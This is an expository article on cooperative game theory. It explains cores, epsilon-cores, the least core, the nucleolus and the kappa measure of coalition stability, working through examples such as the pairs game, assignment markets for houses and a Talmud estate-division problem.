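# Approximate cores in cooperative games and the kappa measure of a coalition's incentive to leave

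## The core of a cooperative game and why it can be empty

A cooperative game is a mathematical model of a group that earns money together and has to divide it. The players can be people, firms or towns, and the model specifies what every subgroup could earn on its own. A division is stable if no subgroup could get more by leaving, and the core is the set of all stable divisions. Some games have no stable division, so their core is empty. In others, a stable division exists but the group settles on an unstable one. Economists and computer scientists therefore also study approximate cores, which allow subgroups to gain from leaving up to a specified limit.

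Kappa is one such number, a share between 0 and 1. A division with a kappa of 0.8 gives every subgroup at least 80 percent of what it could earn on its own. A subgroup that could earn 100 alone gets at least 80, so leaving would add at most 20, a quarter of what it has. At a kappa of 1, no subgroup gains by leaving, and the division is in the core. *Stability in Online Assignment Games* (Martinez, Garrido-Lucero and Grandi, 2025) uses kappa this way for markets of buyers and sellers, though the measure is some decades older.

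### Games, worths and shortfalls

A cooperative game consists of a finite set N of players and a number v(S) for each subset S of N. Any subset is a coalition, and N itself is the grand coalition. The number v(S) is the worth of S, the most that its members can earn without help from anyone else, and the empty coalition has a worth of 0. In a cost game, c(S) replaces v(S) and is the least that S must pay on its own, and the inequalities below are reversed.

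A single number per coalition is enough only if members can freely transfer money to one another one for one, an assumption called transferable utility. The model does not specify how a coalition earns its worth. It also assumes that the players outside S cannot stop S from getting v(S), as Serrano (2007) points out in *Cooperative Games*. A group of firms whose profit depends on whether their rivals merge would need a richer model.

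An allocation x divides v(N) among the players, giving x_i to player i and a total of x(S) to the members of a coalition S. The shortfall of S is v(S) − x(S), the money S would gain by leaving. If it is positive, the members can leave, share the gain equally, and all be better off. If it is zero or negative, they cannot all gain by leaving. Hart calls this quantity the coalition's complaint in the lecture notes *Classical Cooperative Theory I*. The more common term is excess, which many papers define as x(S) − v(S), the negative of the shortfall, but Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Cooperative games with uncertainty*, define it as v(S) − x(S).

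The core is the set of allocations with no positive shortfall:

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

Take three players who earn nothing alone, 1 in any pair, and 2 all together. If each gets 2/3, every pair gets 4/3 and could earn only 1 by leaving, so the allocation is in the core. Giving 1 each to players 1 and 2 and nothing to player 3 is also in the core, since every pair still gets at least 1. Giving all 2 to player 1 is not in the core, because players 2 and 3 get nothing and could earn 1 by leaving together. The core imposes one condition per coalition, so the number of conditions roughly doubles with each extra player and exceeds a million in a game with 20 players.

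Francis Edgeworth described such divisions in 1881 and called them final settlements. Donald Gillies brought the idea into game theory in his 1953 Princeton thesis, and Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, credits him with the first explicit definition. Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues instead that the first definition is in a paper Lloyd Shapley wrote in 1955. Shapley probably also supplied the name "core", according to *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955* (Shubik, 2017), a memoir by a fellow student.

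### Three players and one unit of money

The next example, the pairs game, lowers the earnings of the full group. Any two of the three players earn 1 together, a single player earns nothing, and all three together also earn only 1. Serrano presents this game as a majority vote in which any two of three voters can decide who gets a sum of money. It could equally describe three musicians who compete for a booking that needs two.

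The pairs game has an empty core. An allocation in the core would have to meet three conditions, one for each pair:

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.

Adding the inequalities gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3, because each player appears in two of them. The three players must therefore get at least 1.5 between them, but they have only 1.

The bargaining would never settle. If players 1 and 2 agree on half each, player 3 can offer player 1 a split of 0.6 and 0.4, and then player 2, who now has nothing, can make player 3 a better offer. But some allocations give pairs less to gain by leaving. If two players take half each, player 3 and either partner hold 0.5 and could earn 1, a shortfall of 0.5. If all three split equally, every pair holds 2/3 and has a shortfall of 1/3. No allocation has a smaller maximum shortfall, because the three pairs' shortfalls always add up to 3 − 2 = 1, so the largest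 is at least 1/3. Epsilon-cores use this measure, capping the shortfall at an amount epsilon. The equal split gives each pair 2/3 of what it could earn, so its kappa is 2/3. An outsider would have to add 0.5 to make a stable agreement possible, raising the total to the 1.5 that the proof requires.

Games with more than three players can also have an empty core. Hart notes that voting games have an empty core unless some player holds a veto. Suppose a winning coalition earns 1, a losing one earns 0, and adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. If player i has no veto, the others can win without i, so any core allocation must give them the whole 1 and leave nothing for i. If nobody has a veto, every player must therefore get nothing, which contradicts the requirement that the payoffs add up to 1. If some player does have a veto, giving that player everything is a core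 allocation, because no coalition can win without them.

### Linear programmes and their duals

Adding up the pair conditions was a lucky guess. Linear programming gives a general method for finding the right combination of conditions, and many later results on approximate cores use it too.

A linear programme is the problem of making a sum as large or as small as possible within limits, where the sum and the limits involve only fixed multiples of the unknowns. For example, a baker has 5 kilos of flour and 8 hours of oven time. A loaf uses 1 kilo and 1 hour and earns 3. A cake uses 1 kilo and 2 hours and earns 4. The baker wants to choose the number of loaves a and cakes b to maximise 3a + 4b, subject to a + b ≤ 5 and a + 2b ≤ 8. The best plan is 2 loaves and 3 cakes, which earns 18.

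Every such problem has a dual problem, with one price for each limit. Imagine a rival who wants to buy all the baker's flour and oven time, at p per kilo and q per hour. The baker will sell only if the flour and oven time for a loaf fetch at least 3 and those for a cake at least 4. The rival therefore minimises the total price, 5p + 8q, subject to p + q ≥ 3 and p + 2q ≥ 4. The minimum is 18, at p = 2 and q = 1.

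The two answers agree. Under any acceptable prices, 3a + 4b is at most (p + q)a + (p + 2q)b, which equals p(a + b) + q(a + 2b), which is at most 5p + 8q. No production plan can therefore earn more than any acceptable offer costs, so a plan and an offer with the same value must both be optimal. The duality theorem adds that whenever a best plan exists, it earns exactly what the cheapest offer costs. Shubik recalls that John von Neumann had conjectured the connection by 1947 and that David Gale, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published their results on it in 1951. The plan may involve fractions of a loaf, and allowing fractions also matters for coalitions.

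The core can be put in this form. The problem is to find the smallest total payment, with an amount y_i to each player, that gives every coalition at least its worth. The grand coalition is one of these coalitions, so the minimum is never below v(N). If the minimum equals v(N), the payments that achieve it are a core allocation. If it is higher, the core is empty. In the pairs game the minimum is 1.5, with 0.5 for each player.

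### Balanced weights and the Bondareva-Shapley theorem

The dual of this payment problem has one price, called a weight, for each coalition. The weights w(S) are balanced if none is negative and, for each player, the weights of all the coalitions that contain the player add up to exactly 1. (This is an equality because payments may have either sign. The baker's prices had to reach *at least* a certain level because nobody can bake a negative number of loaves.) The dual problem is to choose balanced weights that maximize the sum of w(S)·v(S) over all coalitions.

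Serrano interprets the weights as time. Each player has one unit of time, w(S) is the fraction of it that each member of S spends working in S, and the sum of w(S)·v(S) is what the players earn in total. Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, similarly describe players as dividing themselves among coalitions. If all the weights are 1, the coalitions split the players into separate teams. Otherwise some of them overlap. With four players, for example, weights of 1/3 on each of {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4} and 2/3 on {2,3,4} are balanced. Player 1 spends a third of the time with each of the others, and each of the others spends the remaining two thirds in {2,3,4}.

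Olga Bondareva in 1963 and, independently, Shapley in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967) proved that a game has a non-empty core if and only if no balanced weights on coalitions give a total value above v(N), the value of the whole group working together. This is the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. Balanced weights can be read as a timetable in which each player divides all of their time among coalitions, so the core is non-empty exactly when no such timetable earns more than the whole group working together full-time.

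One direction uses the same argument as the pairs game. If x is in the core, then v(S) ≤ x(S) for every S, so the sum of w(S)·v(S) is at most the sum of w(S)·x(S). Each player's x_i appears in the second sum with weights that add up to 1, so that sum equals x(N), which is v(N). The other direction follows from duality. If no balanced weights make the sum of w(S)·v(S) greater than v(N), then the largest value of the dual is v(N), which is reached by putting a weight of 1 on the grand coalition. The smallest total payment is then also v(N), and the payments that achieve it form a core allocation.

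In the pairs game, we can give each pair a weight of 1/2. Every player is in two pairs, so the weights are balanced, and the weighted total is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, more than the 1 that the group earns. The payments of 0.5 each also add up to 1.5, so they are the smallest total that satisfies every pair.

It is enough to check the minimal balanced collections, those from which one cannot drop a coalition and still find balanced weights for the rest. Three players have five of these besides the grand coalition: the three single players, a pair with the remaining player (in three versions), and the three pairs. The pairs game meets the first four conditions, with totals of 0, 1, 1 and 1, but fails the last. A three-player game in which pairs earn 1 and single players earn nothing therefore has a nonempty core once the full group earns at least 1.5.

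An example from Shapley and Shubik shows how much the core depends on the worth of the grand coalition. They add a fourth player to the pairs game. This player earns nothing alone or with one partner, any three players earn 1, and all four earn 2. The division that gives each player 1/2 is now in the core, because every pair gets 1 in total, every three get 1.5, and none of these groups could earn more than 1 on its own. Players 1, 2 and 3 still have no stable division among themselves, but they have no reason to leave the grand coalition.

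The theorem needs an extra condition when there are infinitely many players. Cornet and Pintér (2026), in *On the Nonemptiness of the Core*, derive the infinite version from a result in finance, where a set of prices that allows no riskless profit corresponds to a balanced game. They require the worths to be bounded below, and they show with an example that some such condition is necessary. A finite coalition earns 1 per member, a coalition that lacks only finitely many players loses 1 for each missing player, and the grand coalition earns 0. This game is balanced, but its core is empty. In a core allocation, every group of k players would have to get at least k, so the amounts paid to coalitions would have no upper bound, which the definition of the core for infinite games rules out.

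### An empty core and a core out of reach

The worths of the coalitions determine whether the core is empty. In the pairs game it is empty, so neither the players nor a mediator can find a stable division, and the useful question is how close to stable a division can get.

The other difficulty arises in games that do have a core. The players may divide the money badly, as when player 1 takes everything in the three-player game with a total of 2, but a new division fixes that. A new division is not enough if the group has earned less than it could. This can happen in the assignment game, a market where buyers and sellers trade in pairs and each pair has a surplus to divide. Shapley and Shubik showed that this game always has a core, and that an outcome can be stable only if its matching has the largest possible total surplus. Martinez and colleagues observe that real markets often miss that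 matching, because traders arrive one after another or because nobody knows everyone's valuations in advance.

An example from their paper has three buyers, Alice, Bob and Claire, and two sellers, Dori and Edward. Alice and Dori have a surplus of 4 to divide, Bob and Edward 2, and Claire and Edward 5. The best matching is Alice with Dori and Claire with Edward, for a total of 9. Suppose instead that Edward sells to Bob before Claire turns up, and that the two split their surplus equally. The market then earns 6. Claire and Edward hold 1 between them and could have had 5, a shortfall of 4. New prices cannot repair this, since any prices divide 6 among five people who together could earn 9, and the grand coalition itself is short by 3. (Payments that add up to less than v(N) are not an allocation in the strict sense, but the shortfalls mean the same thing.)

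For such a market, a kappa of 1 was possible, and the question is how far below 1 the actual outcome fell. In the pairs game, no allocation has a kappa above 2/3. Both questions can arise in the same game. If players 1 and 2 of the pairs game take half each, kappa is 1/2. The drop from 1 to 2/3 is unavoidable in this game, and the further drop to 1/2 comes from how they chose to divide the total.

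## Epsilon-cores and the least core, 1966 to 1979

Epsilon-cores, which cap every coalition's shortfall at an amount epsilon, date from Shapley and Shubik's *Quasi-Cores in a Monetary Economy with Nonconvex Preferences* (1966). They studied markets where traders may prefer all of one good or all of another to some of each. The core of such a market can be empty, but they showed that with enough traders the market has an outcome so nearly stable that no coalition can profitably upset it. According to *On Quasi-cores, the Shapley Value and the Semivalues*, their paper introduced two types of quasi-core, which game theorists now call the strong and the weak epsilon-core.

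### Two ways to set the limit

The strong epsilon-core allows every coalition the same shortfall, whatever its size:

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every non-empty coalition S other than N.

The weak epsilon-core allows a shortfall of epsilon for each member. If |S| is the number of players in S, the condition becomes

x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε|S|.

When epsilon is 0, both sets are the core. When epsilon is positive, the weak condition is easier to meet, because every coalition has at least one member. With an epsilon of 0.01, a coalition of 500 players may fall short by up to 5 under the weak condition but only by up to 0.01 under the strong one.

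Faigle, Kern and colleagues (1995), in *The Nucleon of Cooperative Games and an Algorithm for Matching Games*, describe the strong epsilon-core as the ordinary core of a modified game in which every coalition except the grand coalition is worth epsilon less. Any result that holds for cores, including the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, therefore also holds for strong epsilon-cores.

In the pairs game, where any two of three players earn 1 and all three also earn 1, the strong condition requires each pair to get at least 1 − ε, so the third player can get at most ε. For ε up to 1, the strong epsilon-core consists of the divisions in which nobody gets more than ε. At ε = 0.5 it ranges from the equal split to half each for two players. At 0.4 the most unequal divisions left have shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. At 1/3 only the equal split remains, and below that the strong epsilon-core is empty, because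 three shares of less than 1/3 cannot add up to 1.

Under the weak condition, a pair may be short by up to 2ε, so nobody may get more than 2ε. The equal split again meets the condition at the smallest epsilon, which is 1/6. Each pair is still 1/3 short, but its two members would have to share the gain from leaving.

Epsilon can naturally be read as the cost of organising a departure. The strong version fits if a breakaway group has to pay one lawyer, whatever its size. The weak version fits better if someone has to find and persuade each member, because the cost then grows with the group. Shapley and Shubik (1963), in *Concepts and Theories of Pure Competition*, had remarked that people may spend much time and money creating a set of intricate coalitions but need little effort to maintain existing ones. An allowance for organising costs therefore makes much less sense for an existing trade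 union or cartel than for scattered buyers who have never met, and a single epsilon for all coalitions ignores this difference.

### The least core

The smallest possible epsilon measures how far a game is from having a stable division. The least core is the strong epsilon-core at that smallest value. Maschler, Peleg and Shapley (1977), in *Geometric Properties of the Kernel, Nucleolus, and Related Solution Concepts*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 1979, studied how it relates to other ways of dividing money. It is the solution of a linear programme whose unknowns are the payments to the players and epsilon itself:

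minimise ε, subject to x(N) = v(N) and x(S) + ε ≥ v(S) for every non-empty coalition S other than N.

Some division always meets these limits if epsilon is large enough. Epsilon cannot be lowered indefinitely, because a coalition and its complement divide v(N) between them, so paying one more means paying the other less. The least core is therefore never empty, unlike the core.

Balanced weights also give the smallest epsilon. Put them on the coalitions other than N, multiply each condition x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε by its weight w(S), and add up the results. The payments on the left add up to v(N), so

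ε ≥ (sum of w(S)·v(S) − v(N)) / (sum of w(S)).

Every choice of balanced weights gives such a lower bound, and by linear programming duality the largest of these bounds equals the smallest epsilon. In the pairs game, a weight of 1/2 on each pair gives (1.5 − 1)/1.5 = 1/3. For the weak version, the divisor is the sum of w(S)·|S|, which always equals the number of players because the weights of the coalitions containing any given player sum to 1. The same weights then give 0.5/3 = 1/6.

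The smallest epsilon is negative when some division makes every coalition strictly lose by leaving. In the earlier example, three players earn 1 in any pair and 2 together. The three pairs' shortfalls add up to 3 − 4 = −1, so the largest is at least −1/3, and only the equal split of 2/3 each attains this bound. The core division (1, 1, 0) is not in the least core, because players 1 and 3 would lose nothing by leaving together.

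In the 1963 memorandum, Shapley and Shubik went through four three-player games in which single players earn nothing, all three together earn 3, and only the worth of a pair varies. They noticed that the size of the core depends on how much a coalition can promise each member, compared with the 1 per player available to the whole group. These games show how the two epsilons differ. By symmetry, the equal split is optimal for both in every game.

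| Worth of each pair | Per head in a pair | Core | Smallest strong epsilon | Smallest weak epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | empty | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | equal split only | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | a hexagon around the equal split | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | every division without negative payments | −1 | −1 |

The weak epsilon in these games is the per-head worth of a pair minus 1. The strong epsilon is the same in the last two games because a single player, who receives 1 and could earn 0 alone, keeps it from falling below −1.

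The programme has one condition for almost every coalition, so solving it directly is impractical for large groups unless the game has some special structure. *Matroid Packing Games* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example. In one case of its model, the players own the links of a network, and a coalition's worth is the number of separate sets of links it holds that each connect the whole network. A triangle of three links is the pairs game, since any two links connect all three points and the third adds nothing. Let ρ be the largest number of separate connecting sets, and ρ_f the largest number if fractions of a set are allowed. If the core is empty, the smallest epsilon is ρ − ρ²/ρ_f. For the triangle, ρ is 1 and ρ_f is 1.5, which gives 1/3 again. The paper also gives a fast way to compute the least core of these games.

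### The nucleolus

The least core limits only the largest shortfall, so it can contain many divisions. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler had proposed in 1969, selects one of them by making the largest shortfall as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on through all the coalitions.

*The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019) explains the idea with an example in which three players have 42 to divide. Players 1 and 2 could earn 20 together, players 1 and 3 could earn 30, and players 2 and 3 could earn 40. A player alone earns nothing.

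An equal split gives each player 14 and each pair 28. Players 2 and 3 are then 12 short, players 1 and 3 are 2 short, and players 1 and 2 have 8 more than they could earn on their own. The worst-off pair can gain only if player 1 gets less. Moving 10 from player 1 to player 2 leaves players 1 and 3 short by 12. Moving the 10 to player 3 gives payments of 4, 14 and 24, and every pair is short by exactly 2. No division can make the largest shortfall smaller, because the pairs' worths add up to 90 and their payments always add up to 84, so the three shortfalls always total 6. The nucleolus is therefore (4, 14, 24). It is also the only point of the least core, so the procedure ends after one round.

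When the least core contains more than one division, a second linear programme follows. It fixes the payments of the coalitions whose shortfall equals the smallest epsilon at every point of the least core, and minimises the largest shortfall among the rest. Faigle and colleagues describe these rounds, which continue until only one division is left.

A debt problem from the Talmud, the central text of rabbinic law, needs two rounds. Three creditors claim 100, 200 and 300 from an estate too small to pay them all. If the estate is 100, the Talmud gives each creditor a third. If it is 300, each gets half of their claim. If it is 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, which is neither equal nor proportional, and Iñarra and colleagues recount that scholars attributed this ruling to a copying error. In 1985 Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler showed that all three rulings are the nucleolus of one kind of game.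 In this game, a coalition's worth is whatever is left after the other creditors are paid in full, or zero if nothing is left.

With an estate of 200, only creditors 2 and 3 together have a positive worth, the 100 that remains after creditor 1 has received 100. In the first round, creditor 1 could secure 0 and the pair could secure 100, which leaves another 100 to divide. Splitting it equally makes the smaller gain as large as possible, so creditor 1 gets 50 and the pair gets 150. The least core allows any split of the 150 that gives creditors 2 and 3 at least 50 each. In the second round, these two are the worst treated of those still undecided, and making the smaller payment as large as possible gives them 75 each.

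The procedure always ends in a single division. If two different divisions tied for the best list of shortfalls, their average would give each coalition the average of its two shortfalls. Because the divisions differ, at least one coalition would have two different shortfalls, and their average would be smaller than the larger one. The averaged division would then have a better list than either of the original two, which contradicts the assumption that their lists were the best.

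In 1971 Elon Kohlberg found a way to recognise the nucleolus without running the rounds. At any division, the coalitions with the largest shortfall form the first collection, adding those with the second largest forms the next, and so on. The division is the nucleolus exactly when each of these collections has balanced weights that are all positive. In the game with 42 to divide, the worst-off coalitions are the three pairs, and weights of 1/2 balance them. If the worst-off coalitions could not be balanced in this way, moving a little money between players would help at least one of these coalitions and hurt none of them.

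If the core is not empty, the nucleolus is in it, since every shortfall in the core is zero or negative. The nucleolus usually lies in the least core as well. Maschler and colleagues proved that it does in games where a player who joins a coalition adds at least what the player earns alone. The condition matters because the strict definition of the nucleolus considers only divisions that give each player at least what they earn alone, and the least core does not have this limit. Iñarra and colleagues drop the limit from their definition and point out that it makes no difference in many economic applications.

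### What an amount of money captures and misses

Suppose player 1 of the pairs game also has a salary of 10 that does not depend on anyone else. Every coalition that contains player 1 now earns 10 more. If player 1 keeps the salary and the three still split the other 1 equally, players 1 and 2 together hold 10⅔ and could earn 11, so they are still 1/3 short. The smallest epsilon stays at 1/3 in the strong version and 1/6 in the weak one. That seems right, since the salary gives nobody a new reason to leave. But a measure based on shares does change for players 1 and 2, who now hold 97 percent of what they could earn instead of 67 percent.

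The nucleolus adjusts to match such changes. If every player has some separate income, each player's payment rises by exactly that income, and if all worths double, all payments double. Iñarra and colleagues call this property covariance. In 1975 A. I. Sobolev proved that the nucleolus is the only rule that gives every game exactly one division and has both covariance and two other properties. The first is that payments do not depend on the players' names. The second is consistency, which means that if some players take their payments and leave, and the rest recalculate what their coalitions could earn by hiring the departed players at those payments, the rule gives the rest what they already have.

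Epsilon doubles when the worths double, so it depends on the unit of account. If the players in the pairs game earn 1 euro, the smallest strong epsilon is 1/3 in euros and 33⅓ in cents. An epsilon of 5 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the currency and the size of the sums at stake.

The strong epsilon also grows with the number of players. Ten separate trios, each playing its own pairs game, can be treated as one game with 30 players. Everybody gets 1/3. A coalition of one pair from every trio holds 20/3 and could earn 10, so it is 10/3 short, and no other division reduces the largest shortfall. The strong epsilon is therefore ten times that of a single trio, although each player's position is unchanged. The weak epsilon remains 1/6, because the 10/3 is divided among 20 members.

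Neither version adjusts a coalition's allowed shortfall for how much the coalition could earn on its own. Suppose two firms could earn 2 and 1,000 separately, but a law requires them to merge, and the merged firm earns only 1,000. The least core gives each firm 1 less than it could earn alone, so the small firm gets 1 and the large one 999. The small firm loses half of what it could earn, and the large one loses a tenth of a percent. The weak version gives the same result here because each coalition that could leave has one member. Dividing the earnings in proportion to what each firm could earn alone would give the small firm 1.996 and the large one 998.004.

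Which division is closer to stable depends on what keeps the firms together. If leaving costs a flat fee of 1, both firms are indifferent between staying and leaving when they receive 1 and 999. The proportional division would fail under this fee, because the large firm could gain nearly 2 by leaving, which exceeds the fee. If instead each firm tolerates a loss of up to 1 percent of its earnings, the proportional division holds, but the small firm leaves under the division with equal shortfalls.

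Measuring a coalition's shortfall in money works for every game. A coalition with a worth of −5 that gets −6 is 1 short, but the ratio of its payment to its worth is 1.2, which looks like a gain. For this reason, Faigle and colleagues restricted the nucleon, their ratio-based counterpart of the nucleolus, to games without negative worths.

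## Markets with and without a core, 1966 to 2003

Shapley and Shubik explained in 1971 why the assignment game, in which buyers and sellers trade in pairs, has a core at any size. If a market has no sides and anyone can pair with anyone, one extra person can be enough to leave it without a core. Shapley and Shubik's 1966 theorem on epsilon-cores and its successors deal with markets that are not guaranteed to have a core.

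### The best matching and its dual

*The Assignment Game I* (Shapley and Shubik, 1971) describes a market for houses in which each seller owns one house, each buyer wants one, and anyone can pay anyone. Seller i values their house at c_i, and buyer j values it at h_ij. If the buyer values it more, trading gives the two a surplus of a_ij = h_ij − c_i, and otherwise a_ij is 0. The price affects only how they divide the surplus. A coalition's worth is the largest total surplus its members can earn by pairing off, so a coalition of only buyers or only sellers is worth nothing.

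Their example has three houses and three buyers, with these surpluses in thousands of dollars:

| | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Buyer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House 1 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| House 2 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| House 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The best matching gives house 1 to buyer 2, house 2 to buyer 3 and house 3 to buyer 1, for a total of 16. Selling house 2 to buyer 2 would be the most valuable single deal, worth 9, but the other four traders could then earn at most 5, for a total of 14.

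Finding the best matching is a linear programme. Let m_ij be 1 if seller i trades with buyer j and 0 if not. The problem is to

maximise the sum of a_ij·m_ij, subject to a total of at most 1 for each seller and each buyer, with no negative m_ij.

These limits allow an m_ij of 1/2, which would mean selling half a house, but fractions never raise the total. Suppose a best plan contains some. A path that follows the fractional trades from trader to trader alternates between sellers and buyers, so if it closes into a loop, the loop has an even number of trades. Raising every other trade a little and lowering the ones between by the same amount leaves each trader's total unchanged. The surplus also stays the same, because if it changed, either this shift or its opposite would improve on the best plan. The shift can continue until one of the trades reaches 0 or 1. If the path does not close, the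 traders at its two ends have room to spare, and the same shift works. Repeating this removes every fraction.

The three musicians of the pairs game form a loop of three trades, so the trades cannot be alternately raised and lowered around it. The half-time plan earns 1.5, while the best real plan earns 1. Vazirani (2023), in *LP-Duality Theory and the Cores of Games*, attributes the assignment game's whole-number solutions to a property of the limits called total unimodularity, and argues that the 1971 proof depends on those solutions.

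The dual problem has one price for each limit, and so one for each trader. Write s_i for seller i and b_j for buyer j. The problem is to

minimise the sum of all s_i and b_j, subject to s_i + b_j ≥ a_ij for every seller i and buyer j, with no negative s_i or b_j.

Shapley and Shubik proved that the solutions of this dual problem are exactly the core allocations. Payoffs that solve the dual add up, by duality, to the surplus of the best matching, which is v(N), so they are an allocation. A coalition's worth is the total surplus of the best pairs it can form. Each of those pairs gets at least its surplus, and members without a partner get at least 0, so no coalition has a positive shortfall. Conversely, a core allocation gives every pair at least its surplus and nobody less than 0, so it satisfies the dual's constraints. Its total is v(N), the smallest total those constraints allow, so it solves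 the dual.

It is thus enough to check single pairs and that nobody gets less than 0. With ten sellers and ten buyers, that means checking 100 pairs and 20 individuals instead of more than a million coalitions. Vazirani contrasts this with the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, whose linear programme has a variable for every coalition and therefore led to no fast algorithms.

### Prices, and who gets nothing

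In the housing example, one core allocation gives the sellers 4, 5.5 and 0 and the buyers 2, 4 and 0.5. Adding the sellers' own valuations gives prices of $22,000, $20,500 and $19,000. At these prices buyer 1 would gain $1,000 from house 1, $1,500 from house 2 and $2,000 from house 3, so picks house 3. Buyer 2 does best with house 1, and buyer 3 would lose money on any house except house 2. The buyers reach the best matching even though each one chooses separately by comparing prices.

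The lowest prices in the core are $21,000, $20,000 and $19,000, and the highest are $23,000, $21,000 and $20,000. The low prices are the best core outcome for every buyer and the worst for every seller, and the high prices are the reverse. The sellers together can get anything from 8 to 12 of the 16, so the core leaves much of the bargaining between the two sides open. Vazirani (2024), in *Equitable Core Imputations via a New Adaptation of The Primal-Dual Framework*, objects that the core guarantees nothing to any single trader, because each earns 0 alone, and proposes choosing the core allocation that makes the smallest payoffs as large as possible.

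If a best matching leaves a trader without a partner, that trader gets nothing anywhere in the core, because the matched pairs must already receive all of v(N). Shapley and Shubik saw this as a weakness and illustrated it with a horse market described by the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk. Eight sellers value their horses at between $10 and $26, and ten buyers value a horse at between $15 and $30. In the core, five horses are sold at a single price between $21 and $21.50. The lowest price, $21, is the sixth-highest valuation among the buyers, and the buyer with that valuation gets nothing. If this buyer left, the lowest price would drop to $20, so the sellers might well pay the buyer to stay. The core doesn't reflect this, because it depends only on what coalitions can earn, not on what they can threaten.

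New prices could not fix the market in which Edward sold to Bob instead of Claire, and the dual shows that the same is true of every matching that produces less than the largest possible surplus. Payoffs that leave no pair short must add up to at least the minimum of the dual, which equals that largest surplus. Traders in a less valuable matching have less than this to divide, so at least one pair is short whatever prices they set.

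### Markets that need many traders

Other markets can have an empty core because goods are indivisible or because traders' preferences are not convex. Preferences are convex if a mixture of two equally good bundles is always at least as good as either one. Suppose several people own one ski each. A pair of skis is worth 1 to anyone, a single ski is worth nothing, and nobody needs a second pair. Two skis and no money are then as good as no skis and 1 in money. But the average of these bundles, one ski and 0.5 in money, is worth only 0.5. With three people, this market is the pairs game, and its core is empty.

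Shapley and Shubik's 1966 theorem covers markets of this kind that have a fixed number of trader types and grow by replication, which means adding traders of every type in the same proportions. Each trader's utility rises one for one with money, and traders can pay each other freely. Under these conditions, for any positive epsilon, the epsilon-core is non-empty once the market is large enough.

The proof compares the market with an imaginary one in which traders can enjoy averages. In the imaginary ski market, a single ski is worth 1/2, as if its owner had a pair half the time. Preferences there are convex, so the market has a core, in which a ski costs 1/2 and everyone ends up with 1/2. With an even number of people, the real market can match this exactly by giving some people two skis and others money. With an odd number, one ski goes to waste and the market earns 1/2 less than the imaginary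 one. The loss stays at 1/2 as the market grows, so the loss per person shrinks toward zero.

With several goods, more traders may end up with a bundle that falls between the ones they want. A lemma by Shapley and Jon Folkman limits the number of such traders to the number of goods, however many traders there are. Ross Starr used the same reasoning in 1969 to show that large markets have prices that almost balance supply and demand even when preferences aren't convex.

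In *On Approximate Cores of Non-Convex Economies*, Grodal, Trockel and Weber (1984) gave a rate for this improvement in markets where payoffs cannot be transferred in money. They measured epsilon as the amount of every good that a departing coalition must be able to give up per member. If the traders' possessions are bounded and their preferences do not vary too much, the epsilon needed falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of traders.

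### From markets to games

The core can also be empty when preferences are convex. Wooders (1983), in *The Epsilon Core of a Large Replica Game*, gives an example where each person has one unit of a raw material, and turning it into something useful takes two people working together. A third person adds nothing, so a group of even size produces one unit per member and a group of odd size produces one unit less than that. Preferences are convex, and so is the set of things that any given group can produce, but with more than two people the core is empty whenever their number is odd. This happens because people have to form groups, and the population may not divide evenly into groups of the right size.

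Wooders therefore worked with games directly instead of with a particular kind of market. A game has T types of player and r players of each type, and players of the same type are interchangeable. The theorem needs three conditions:

- Two separate coalitions can earn at least as much by merging, since they can always go on working separately.
- A constant that does not depend on r limits the payoff per head.
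- The set of payoffs that the full group can achieve is convex, which always holds when players can transfer money freely.

Then for every positive epsilon, the weak epsilon-core, which caps the shortfall per member, is nonempty whenever the number of copies, r, is large enough. If players can also throw payoff away, a single list of payoffs, one for each type, works for all sufficiently large r.

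Replication works because it turns part-time coalitions into full-time ones. In the pairs game with three players, the balanced weights that prove the core is empty describe a timetable in which each player spends half their time with each of the others. If each player has a copy, player 1 can work full-time with player 2, the copy of player 1 with player 3, and the copies of players 2 and 3 with each other. The six players then earn 3, twice the 1.5 from the timetable. Any timetable whose weights are fractions with a common denominator d becomes feasible when there are d players of each type. Larger games also contain larger coalitions, which might earn more. But the payoff per head has a limit, and merging never lowers earnings, so for any given epsilon, there is a size beyond which the further gain per head is smaller than epsilon.

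Shubik and Wooders (1983), in *Approximate Cores of Replica Games and Economies*, applied the idea to clubs and shared facilities. When a few people share a swimming pool, each new member lowers the cost for the rest, but eventually the pool gets crowded. The best arrangement splits the population into clubs of a good size, and the core can be empty when the population does not divide evenly into such clubs. Shubik and Wooders dropped the convexity condition and proved the weaker result that the market can deliver the nearly stable payoffs to all but a small fraction of the players.

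Wooders's theorem does not specify how many players are enough. Kovalenkov and Wooders, in *Advances in the Theory of Large Cooperative Games*, provide a formula for games with transferable money. Their conditions are:

- The players fall into at most T types, and exchanging players for others of the same type changes a coalition's worth by at most δ per member.
- No coalition earns more than C per head.
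- Any coalition can split into groups of at most B members and lose no more than β per head.

The weak epsilon-core is then non-empty whenever

ε ≥ T·C·(B − 1)/n + δ + β.

The first term can be read as each player's share of the compensation for leftover players. After the players form groups of at most B, each type may have up to B − 1 members left over, each of whom could claim up to C, and the total is divided among all n players. The last two terms do not shrink as n grows. They measure how far the players are from being interchangeable and how much value the small groups miss.

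In one example, firms hire up to three workers each. Workers have a quality between 0 and 1, firms have a quality between 1 and 2, and a firm and its workers earn the sum of their qualities. Players may all differ, so each type is an interval of quality, and narrower intervals make δ smaller but T larger. For an epsilon of 0.1, the formula guarantees a stable enough division with 4,800 players. This is only an upper bound on the number needed, and a market with far fewer players may also have such a division, or even a core.

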